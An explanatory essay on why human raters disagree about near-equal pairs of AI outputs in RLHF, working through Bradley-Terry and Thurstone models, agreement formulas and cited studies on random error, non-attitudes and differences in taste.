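# Why raters disagree about close pairs of AI outputs: random error, taste or missed flaws

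## How raters compare model outputs and why agreement falls on close pairs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on people's judgments of what it writes. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers gather tens of thousands of these choices, train a second model to predict them, and use the second model's scores to adjust the first. The method suits tasks with no single correct answer, such as summarising a post or giving advice, because people can usually recognise a better answer more easily than they can explain what makes it better.

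Raters are people who compare model outputs, and an AI model that does the same job is an AI rater. Raters often disagree, especially on close pairs. A close pair is two outputs for the same prompt that raters find nearly equal in quality, given the information they have. How a developer should respond to the disagreement depends on its cause, which the developer can't determine from the votes alone.

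Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. All 22 raters chose the same summary of a post by someone dating a married man, but the raters split 11 to 11 on a post by someone planning a road trip across the United States. Both road-trip summaries contained the question of whether to revisit childhood places or go somewhere new, but one put a question about the best route first. The reason for the disagreement can't be determined from the vote split, meaning the shares of raters who choose each output.

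### Collecting the votes

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set a pattern that later projects followed. The team at OpenAI hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling firms to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. Raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

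*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a looser scheme used at Anthropic, another AI company. Raters chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn they chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, then continued the conversation from that reply. For a separate dataset on harmful behaviour, they picked the worse reply. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" meant and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Raters often preferred replies with broken web links.

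Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common rating scales. One has five points with a tie in the middle, and the other has eight points and no tie, which forces a choice. With either scale, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and record only which output was chosen and which was rejected. Bai and colleagues also dropped every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, so many of the closest pairs were missing from their dataset.

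Votes are expensive to collect. Lambert gives a rough figure of $500,000 for a small contract with a data vendor that covers six weeks of deliveries. Stiennon and colleagues usually bought one vote per pair so that they could cover more pairs, and drew only 10 to 20 percent of each rater's questions from a shared pool. A single vote records one winner and one loser, so a pair that would split raters 51 to 49 looks the same as one that would split them 99 to 1.

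Lambert explains that comparisons are most useful for training when the outputs come from the current model or a close relative. Developers therefore sample both outputs in a pair from roughly the same model, and collect new pairs as it improves. Close pairs keep appearing because two answers from one well-trained model tend to share its strengths. Lambert gives the example of a pair that ChatGPT once presented for a vote, in which two test models had written almost the same thing.

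### From votes to scores

A reward model is a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, that number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

To get numbers out of choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Give every output a positive strength, and suppose that the chance of choosing A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to a score, call the difference between the two scores Δ, and the rule becomes

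P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This is the logistic function of the score gap. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. Lambert derives the rule in *Lecture 2* and calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), using natural logarithms. It is 0.69 when the reward model scores the two outputs equally, 0.13 when the chosen output leads by 2, and 2.13 when the chosen output trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. If a share q of raters prefers A, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted chance of A being chosen equals q, which makes the score gap (A's score minus B's) log(q / (1 − q)). That gap is 0 for an even split,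 about 0.4 for 60 to 40 and about 1.4 for 80 to 20. It is the vote split on another scale, so it carries no additional information about the raters' reasons. With a single vote per pair, the reward model can only approximate the split, by pooling similar pairs.

To check how well the curve fits, Bai and colleagues grouped held-out pairs by score gap and counted how often the rater had chosen the higher-scoring reply. The results followed the logistic curve very closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data. With a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, raters chose the higher-scoring reply slightly more often than the curve predicted.

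The scores then steer the language model through reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. To stop the model from drifting into text unlike anything the reward model has met, Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty:

total reward = score − β log(π_new / π_start)

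Here π_new and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting versions of the language model assign to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

As training continues, the answers cluster near the top of the scale, and the next adjustment depends on differences between strong answers, where scores are least reliable. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models to score well on one reward model and checked them with the other. The two reward models' scores matched early in training but later diverged, with the one used for training giving higher scores.

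### Why agreement has to fall as outputs converge

Between-rater agreement is how often two raters make the same choice on the same pair. Take two raters who choose independently, each with chance p of picking A. Both pick A with probability p × p. Both pick B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Those are the only two ways to agree, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Putting the Bradley-Terry value of p into this gives agreement as a function of the score gap.

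| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better-scored output (p) | Both choose it | Both choose the other | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.387 | 0.143 | 53% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.534 | 0.072 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 79% |

Agreement falls toward 50 percent as the outputs become more similar, even if the raters remain just as careful. If a developer's raters agree less after its model improves, that alone doesn't show that the raters have become worse.

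The curve is also very flat near the bottom. The formula can be written as ½ + 2(p − ½)², so for small gaps, agreement's excess over one half shrinks with the square of the gap. Agreement falls 18 points when the gap shrinks from 2 to 1, but only 3 points when it shrinks from 0.5 to 0, even though 62 percent of choices still go one way at a gap of 0.5. Distinguishing 53 percent agreement from 50 with ordinary statistical confidence takes roughly a thousand pairs with two votes each, and few projects collect that many close pairs.

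The derivation uses only p, the share of choices that go to A, so it holds regardless of why raters made those choices.

### Measurements from 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement by difficulty in an appendix. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning and was sampled to produce more varied output. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of these pairs. The easiest comparisons were between a human-written summary and one from a weaker model that had no feedback training, and agreement on these was about 80 percent. If all the pairs in each group had the same score gap, the formula would put that gap at about 2.1 for the easy group and 1.2 for the hard one, so convergence could account for the whole drop in agreement.

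When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95 percent. The formula does not apply to this figure because people who confer no longer choose independently. The rise does imply that few of the disagreements were firm enough to remain after discussion. But agreement would rise whether one researcher pointed out a mistake in a summary, admitted to having misread it, or gave way to end the argument, so the figure does not show why they first disagreed. The appendix gives neither the number of pairs discussed nor the way the researchers picked them.

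The hired raters agreed with each other 72 percent of the time in the training data. Taking the majority of three votes raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. All these rates leave out comparisons where someone said they had no preference, which probably makes the rates higher. OpenAI's next large project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), covered a much broader range of tasks and found similar agreement: 72.6 percent among the raters who produced its training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group.

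Bai and colleagues found much lower agreement. Their researchers and raters agreed on about 63 percent of choices, which they called poor. Factors other than close pairs could explain this. They had not selected raters for agreement, had given them light instructions, and had measured agreement on about 320 examples. They suspected these examples were an unlucky sample, since their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

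More tellingly, the reward model's accuracy (how often it favoured the reply the rater had chosen) fell as they raised the minimum score that both replies in a pair had to exceed. It also fell across generations of data, from 74 percent on replies from their initial model to 70 percent on replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several candidates (usually 16), and 67 percent on replies from models trained with reinforcement learning.

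Bai and colleagues attribute the fall at high scores to a combination of three effects. Telling sophisticated answers apart may be harder and require greater capability. The dataset contains fewer very good answers to learn from. Two answers that both score highly also tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to distinguish than a random pair. The shortage of very good answers affects the reward model but not whether two people agree. The similarity of scores lowers agreement in the way the table shows. At a gap of 0.5, even a reward model with perfectly correct scores would match a given rater's choice only 62 percent of the time. Only the difficulty of sophisticated answers suggests that raters might also be making mistakes, and Bai and colleagues did not measure how much of the fall it explains.

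### Agreement on stronger models

More recent studies use better systems and, often, better-qualified raters. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. They agreed 71 percent of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs.

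These figures are almost the same as those for OpenAI's hired raters on Reddit summaries in 2020. That is consistent with the idea that agreement falls as models get better, because agreement depends on the gap between the two outputs and only indirectly on how good they are. *GDPval* includes comparisons of model work with a human professional's, and those can differ widely in quality.

Subject matter also affects agreement. The study of research reports measures agreement with kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. The study treats 71.4 percent as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these votes, and attributes most of its own model's remaining error to samples that are "genuinely ambiguous". But 71.4 percent is not necessarily a ceiling, because a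 model that always picked the more popular report would match an individual expert at least as often as two experts match each other. If p is the share of experts who prefer that report, the model matches an expert with probability p, and two experts match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never larger than p when p is at least one half. A low agreement rate also does not by itself show that a pair is ambiguous rather than difficult.

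The cleanest evidence on how closeness affects agreement comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), which varied closeness while keeping the task fixed. Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports from six AI research tools on computer science questions, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set of three reports. Overall agreement was 55.0 percent. It rose substantially when the comparison was restricted to three tools of clearly different quality (one high, one middling and one low), and was lower among tools of similar quality. The paper also lists comparable benchmarks with only three or four systems each, where agreement ranges from 68 to 84 percent. But another benchmark it lists, with seven systems, reports a kappa of 0.87, so the number of systems does not fully explain the differences in agreement.

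Their 55.0 percent also needs care because the experts could declare ties, and if one declared a tie and the other chose an output, that counted as a disagreement. Hwang and colleagues write that giving half credit for such cases raises the figure to 82.9 percent. Half credit for all of the remaining 45 percent would raise it to only 77.5 percent, so they must have given these cases more than half credit. Even so, the treatment of ties clearly changes the result by more than most differences between studies.

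Agreement is lower still when raters compare versions of a single model. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three evaluators each judged 450 comparisons among three versions of one model that differed in their later training. They could also answer that the two outputs were tied or that both had failed, and kappa was 0.142. The paper rightly notes that people can disagree on single prompts and still favour the same version overall. By the formula, if 60 percent of choices go to one version, two raters agree on only 52 percent of pairs, but a 60 to 40 lead is clear over several hundred pairs.

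*JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to testing the formula. Its raters compared outputs built to differ in quality and preferred the better one 66.9 percent of the time. With p = 0.669, p² + (1 − p)² gives an expected agreement of 55.7 percent, close to the measured 55.3 percent. The match is weaker support than it appears, because the raters saw different outputs, so the statistic compares their general leanings rather than their verdicts on the same pair.

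At the other end, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of around 80 percent on pairs of legal answers, based on a blind second check of 5 percent of its data, and credits its raters' detailed scoring guide. The guide may well have helped, but the pairs were also often unevenly matched, because strong commercial models supplied a larger share of the winning answers and mid-sized models more of the losing ones.

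### One vote split, three possible causes

A score gap of 1 between two outputs corresponds to a 73 to 27 split among raters, which means two raters picked at random agree 61 percent of the time. That agreement rate would be the same whether the split came from random error, differences in taste, or flaws that some raters missed. Telling these explanations apart requires other measurements, such as same-rater consistency, which is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found 68.0 percent consistency in a small sample after three days.

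The split may be random error, where all the raters lean toward A but lapses of attention or passing moods lead them to choose B 27 percent of the time. It may be a difference in taste, where 73 percent of raters consistently prefer what A offers, 27 percent consistently prefer what B offers, and more information would not change either group's choice. Or it may come from a missed flaw, where A has a defect that only the 27 percent who chose B noticed, and the majority would change their choice if they noticed it too.

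## Disagreement as random error

A psychologist gave a mathematical account of random error almost a century before anyone rated chatbots.

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone began with an observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two handwriting samples, several times and doesn't always give the same answer. He concluded that the observer's impression of each item fluctuates around a typical value. He called this impression a "discriminal process" and left open whether it was psychological, neural or chemical, because his argument didn't depend on which it was.

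### Thurstone's model

In modern notation, each time a rater reads output A,

perceived quality of A = S_A + ε_A

Here S_A is the typical impression, which stands for the output's true quality, and ε_A is a random term that changes with every reading. Thurstone spaced his scale of quality so that ε_A follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Its standard deviation, σ_A, is larger for more ambiguous outputs, which can seem good to a person one day and poor the next.

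The rater chooses A whenever A's perceived quality is higher than B's at that moment. The difference between the two impressions is also normal, so the chance of choosing A is

P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and r is the correlation between the two random terms. A rater in a generous mood overrates both samples, which makes r positive, and the shared error cancels in the comparison. Contrast has the opposite effect. If one sample seems unusually fine, the other may look worse than usual, which makes r negative and the choice harder to predict. Thurstone thought contrast was slight for complicated material such as handwriting, and set r to zero in the simplified versions of his law.

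In the simplest version, every sample also has the same σ, so the denominator becomes σ√2. The table shows the results for four gaps in true quality.

| True gap | Chance of choosing the better output | Chance that two readings give opposite choices | Votes needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 92% | 15% | 3 |
| 1σ | 76% | 36% | 9 |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 46% | about 35 |
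| 0.1σ | 53% | 50% | about 850 |

As the gap shrinks, the choice approaches a coin flip.

The Bradley-Terry model gives almost the same curve as Thurstone's. If the random terms follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly skewed, instead of a normal one, Thurstone's argument leads exactly to the logistic rule used to train reward models. A developer who trains with the Bradley-Terry model can therefore interpret every minority vote as random error, although the training doesn't require that interpretation.

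"True quality" here means only S_A, the centre of people's impressions. A balance can settle which of two weights is heavier, but no comparable test exists for handwriting. Thurstone made this point in a companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, where he explained that the proportions in his law are proportions of similar judgments, not of correct ones. If everyone overlooks the same mistake, S_A will be in the wrong place, and the error can't be detected from within the model.

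### One rater twice, or two raters once

Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, he had to assume that their impressions also form a single bell curve. He thought this was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way", with prejudices for or against particular features of a sample, as it would be if raters differed in taste.

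Without such a split, two votes on a pair are draws from the same distribution, whether they come from two people or from one person on two occasions. Raters should therefore agree with themselves as often as they agree with each other. If votes on a pair divide 73 to 27, one rater who judged it twice would contradict themselves 39 percent of the time, as often as two raters would contradict each other. This assumes that the two readings are independent. A rater who remembers the first choice will tend to repeat it, and so look more consistent than the model predicts.

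Few datasets allow the comparison. *Whose Gold?* (2026) studies disagreement between pools of raters. It had to leave out PRISM, a large collection of conversations in which people scored chatbot replies, because only one participant rated each conversation. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own queries, so those answers had no second rater either.

The repeated judgments bear on a weaker prediction, that consistency should fall as the outputs become closer. Ten participants repeated 75 judgments in total. They chose the same output again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (59 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but chance could easily produce it in so small a sample. Some of the apparent contradictions may also be small changes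 of mind, since participants who switched to the "about the same" rating did not prefer the same output twice.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, came closer to a direct comparison. They took 720 examples from Bai and colleagues' dataset, each with two replies, and recruited 33 people from a graduate computer science course. Each person scored replies one at a time from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, compared the same replies in pairs, choosing one or stating no preference. Two people judged each example.

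A person's choice matched the preference implied by their own scores 60 percent of the time. Two different people agreed 59 percent of the time when choosing and 54 percent when the researchers derived preferences from scores. These rates are nearly equal, as Thurstone's model predicts. The difference is wider in kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.50 for people against themselves, and 0.40 and 0.38 for people against each other. The change of format probably introduced some inconsistency, so people might have matched themselves more often if they had chosen twice. Random error could explain much of the disagreement in this dataset, but probably not all of it.

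Reading behaviour also gives some support to the idea that raters' impressions fluctuate. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters moved through the text before choosing. Raters who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice disagreed with each other more often, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of indecision. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed. Some of the error may therefore come from hasty reading, which a developer could reduce by giving raters more time.

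People also agree with an automated judge more often when its scores for two outputs are further apart. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, people preferred the output the judge scored higher about half the time when the scores differed by less than two points, and 87 percent of the time when they differed by more than ten. This pattern fits Thurstone's curve, but it would also fit any other process in which a larger difference sways more people.

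Some judgments of AI outputs are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rescored a pair after a substantial delay, with the responses in reversed order, every new score was within one point of the old one. That tolerance is generous, since one point also separates "slightly better" from "about the same" in the study of repeated preferences. Still, the result suggests that raters can form a stable impression of two texts while being unsure which they prefer.

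### What averaging can and cannot remove

If random error fully explains the disagreement, the remedy is to collect more votes. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the majority will favor the output that typically makes the better impression. Very close pairs need many votes because the number required grows with the inverse square of the gap between the outputs, so halving the gap quadruples the votes needed.

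The summary comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough check. If raters and researchers were equally noisy and every pair equally hard, single raters' 72 percent agreement with researchers would imply that each person chose the better summary 83 percent of the time. A majority of three raters would then choose it 92 percent of the time and agree with a researcher on 78 percent of pairs, close to the measured 77 percent. This match is consistent with random error, but it would also appear if raters and researchers came from one population with the same mixture of stable tastes.

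Averaging fails when the errors lean in one direction. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but 60 percent of raters choose whichever they see first. If A always comes first, A will get about 600 of a thousand votes, and the reward model will learn to score it higher than B. Showing B first to half the raters solves the problem, because the errors then favor each output equally and cancel out.

People seem fairly resistant to position bias. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found no tendency to choose either the first or the second response. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, people chose the first response 43 percent of the time and the second 37 percent. But the first responses had received slightly higher scores when people saw them separately, so people probably chose them more often because they were better.

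AI raters have been less reliable. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to choose between two answers, then asked again with the order reversed. They recorded a tie whenever the choice changed. The instructions did not offer a tie as an answer, so the model apparently changed its choice on all the pairs recorded as ties, which were 47 percent of the total. Newer models also show the effect. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 made the same choice in both orders in only 72 to 76 percent of cases when judging significance or clarity. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed this order effect.

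### Conflicts between ratings and choices

Answer format is harder to correct for than the order of the two outputs. A developer can balance the two orders, but has no neutral way of asking for an opinion to check a rating or a choice against.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating answers and choosing between them lead to the same preferences. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated each answer from 1 to 7, and another 13 chose between the answers in each pair or called them equal. Four workers judged every item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgments. They converted the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4. The converted ratings and the choices conflicted on 59 percent of pairs.

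This figure overstates the conflict. In only 14 percent of pairs did the ratings favour one answer and the choices favour the other. The other 45 percent counted as disagreements because they were tied in one format but not in the other. Ties also inflate disagreement between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two human raters gave the same verdict only 44 percent of the time, but they contradicted each other only 10 percent of the time.

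Different people supplied the ratings and the choices, so the 59 percent also includes ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among people who made choices, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and got 62.7 percent. Under the same rule, the two formats agreed 63.1 percent of the time, so changing the format reduced agreement little more than changing the raters did. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure compares a single vote with a majority, while the second compares two combined judgments, which should agree more often.

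Conflicts between ratings and choices were more common when the answers seemed close, as Thurstone would expect. Among pairs with different ratings, the average difference was 1.58 points when the choices favored the higher-rated answer and 1.28 when they favored the lower-rated one. Votes on the conflicting pairs were also more evenly split.

But noise does not explain all the differences between the formats. In one task, a model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. Three people compared two answers side by side, and two of them preferred the second, one because it "manages to make a riddle out of it". People who rated the answers separately gave the first a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more rules. Raters seem to have paid more attention to how interesting the answers were when they saw them side by side, and more to the instructions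 when they saw each one alone.

A difference of this kind can carry over into models trained on the feedback. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated the picked answers by rating them, those picked by the ratings-trained model won 47.7 percent of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and those picked by the choice-trained model won 42.0 percent. When it evaluated them by choosing, the choice-trained model led by 47.3 to 43.9 percent. Random error would weaken both reward models, but it would not give each an advantage in the format that produced its training data. The pattern was less clear with human evaluators. The choice-trained model did much better when people chose, but the two did about equally well when people rated.

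Dsouza and Kovatchev argued that the difficulty of judging depends more on the format than on the example. Raters differed sharply on 10 percent of items when scoring and 13 percent when choosing, but the two sets of items overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance alone would give an overlap of a little over 0.1. However, with two raters per example, random error would also produce a low overlap, because whether two people differ sharply on a close pair is largely luck and might not recur even if they answered in the same format again. The study did not repeat judgments within a format, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

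They also pooled the scores and choices, which gave four judgments per example, and agreement stayed at about 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They took this as a sign that the formats measure different things. But alpha describes how well single judgments agree, so adding judgments of the same quality would leave it unchanged even if their average became more accurate.

Another weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgments of aesthetic quality, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the very ends of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. These habits largely cancel when one person scores both outputs in a pair, but not when different people score them. The study found higher agreement with pairwise choices than with ratings, but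 Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage for either.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In Thurstone's model, a rater's answers fluctuate around a typical impression. Survey researchers have long doubted that people always have one. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called these answers non-attitudes. People give them because someone has asked, out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate.

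Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied this research to AI feedback in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They sort raters' responses into four types and suggest that developers leave out or discount non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, fix the task where the response is a measurement artifact such as a misreading, and train on genuine preferences.

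One study compared pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had scored on the 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent), the scores differed by at least 15 points. This overstates how often people contradicted themselves, because in 70 of the 136 the prompt was the same but the reply was not, and a different reply may deserve a different score. An appendix to the study applies the same thresholds to a pool of 43,933 pairs and reports a rate of 55 percent, without explaining why the pool is so much larger.

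The researchers kept only cases with the same prompt, reply and chatbot, which left 44, and classified each by hand. The score differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion | 25 | "Hello", answered with an ordinary greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
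| Measurement artifact | A misreading or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real but unsettled attitude | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

It is hard to imagine an opinion that would produce all three scores for the greeting. The proportions in the table are weaker evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases that were already inconsistent, and did not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 25 cases do not show how common non-attitudes are. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, and none of those on subjective or value-laden material. Much of that pattern follows from their method, because they used the type of content, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it,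 to classify the cases. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system would be. They found three pairs of differently worded requests that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 17 percent of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

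Comparing average scores helps distinguish random error from bias. On a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22 percent of raters changed their score by more than 30 points between the two versions, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the changes went both ways and cancelled out. On the reactor pair, 24 percent of raters changed their score by that much, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two requests are equally harmful, as one researcher judged, the difference in wording led many raters to change their scores in the same direction, and adding raters would not close the gap.

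Inconsistent raters also judged harm more leniently. Ghafouri and colleagues measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variation in the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random samples of that rater's scores. The less consistent half rated harm 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased toward leniency rather than being symmetric noise.

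That conclusion depends on how inconsistency is measured. Requests within one theme can range from mild to severe, so a rater who carefully distinguishes them will also give widely varying scores. That rater would count as inconsistent, and would also appear lenient for marking mild requests as mild. Having the same people rate the same requests again would avoid this problem.

In simulations with five raters per request, leaving out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6 percent of requests. According to an appendix, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Small panels are unstable in either case. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

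Ghafouri and colleagues considered whether inattention could explain their results, and replied that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. Age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between people. Another objection is that a richer Bradley-Terry model could account for the noise by giving each rater their own error rate. The researchers agree that if a rater picks A in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference and train on it. But they worry that such a model cannot distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a response to wording and order that a reward model should not learn.

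All of this evidence comes from single scores on a 100-point scale, not from close pairs. Choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than placing one on a scale, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, and a passing mood that shifts both impressions will cancel out. But when two strong answers are nearly identical, a rater may have no opinion to report. If the rater then picks at random, the vote is a coin flip, as in Thurstone's model when the gap is zero, and over many votes this doesn't bias the average. But if such raters share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, their votes will add up to what looks like a real preference.

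## Disagreement as a difference in taste

Raters can also split evenly when they all have firm opinions. Someone who wants a thorough answer and someone who wants a short one may each choose immediately and make the same choice a week later, yet never agree with each other. Collecting more votes gives a more exact estimate of how many people hold each preference, but it won't settle a difference in taste.

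### Raters with their own weights

Thurstone's model has one typical impression of each output, which all raters share. To allow for taste, describe each output by its features, such as length, format, depth and tone, and give every rater their own weight for each feature. With two features, rater i's score for output A is

score_i(A) = w_i1 · x_1(A) + w_i2 · x_2(A)

Here x_1(A) and x_2(A) are the amounts of the two features in A, and w_i1 and w_i2 are how much rater i cares about them. A weight can be negative, for example for a rater who dislikes bullet points. The rater's own score gap between A and B is then

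Δ_i = w_i1 · d_1 + w_i2 · d_2

where d_1 and d_2 are the differences between A and B on each feature. The chance that rater i chooses A is the logistic function of Δ_i, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Raters still make random errors, but rarely when their own gap is large.

Suppose two answers explain how vaccines work. On a ten-point scale, answer A gets 8 for depth and 2 for plainness, and answer B gets 2 for depth and 8 for plainness. Half the raters are specialists, who give depth a weight of 1 and plainness a weight of 0.25. The other half are newcomers, who reverse those weights. A specialist scores A at 8.5 and B at 4, while a newcomer scores A at 4 and B at 8.5. Every rater scores one answer 4.5 points higher than the other and will choose it 98.9 percent of the time. Yet the vote splits evenly, and both answers average 6.25. A reward model that fits this vote split will score the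 two answers equally.

The split depends on the mix of raters. If 73 percent of the raters were specialists, the vote would come out close to 73 to 27. A developer could then reverse the result by hiring more newcomers, even if no rater changed their mind. The votes also don't measure how strongly raters prefer an output. If 60 percent of raters prefer A by 3 points and 40 percent prefer B by 4.5, the average gap is zero, but A still gets about 58 percent of the votes.

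### Close in value or different in kind

The vaccine answers are very different in kind and are equal in value only on average. Two nearly identical answers can also split raters evenly. In the table, the two groups of raters stay the same, but the answers are more alike.

| Answer A (depth, plainness) | Answer B (depth, plainness) | Specialists' gap | Newcomers' gap | Vote split | Same-rater consistency |
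|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 50 to 50 | 98% |
| 5.3, 4.7 | 4.7, 5.3 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 50 to 50 | 52% |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 50 to 50 | 50% |

In the middle row, the raters' tastes differ as much as before, but the answers barely differ in the qualities the raters weigh differently, so most of the disagreement is random error.

The same thing happens when tastes vary smoothly instead of falling into two groups. Suppose the raters' gaps follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the random error in a single comparison has standard deviation s. The share of votes for A is then

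share choosing A = Φ(m / √(τ² + s²))

Votes can fit Thurstone's law perfectly even if most of the variation is taste, because taste only adds a term to his curve. He worried about groups that split into camps, but a smooth spread of tastes would fit his law and go unnoticed.

The size of τ depends on the outputs as well as on the raters. With two features,

τ² = d_1² · Var(w_1) + d_2² · Var(w_2) + 2 · d_1 · d_2 · Cov(w_1, w_2)

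where Var and Cov are the variances and covariance of the weights across raters. Halving both feature differences halves τ, and it also halves the average gap m. If s stays about the same, random error makes up a growing share of the disagreement as the outputs become more alike. Taste is therefore a good explanation for an even split between two answers that take different approaches, and a poor one for an even split between two paraphrases.

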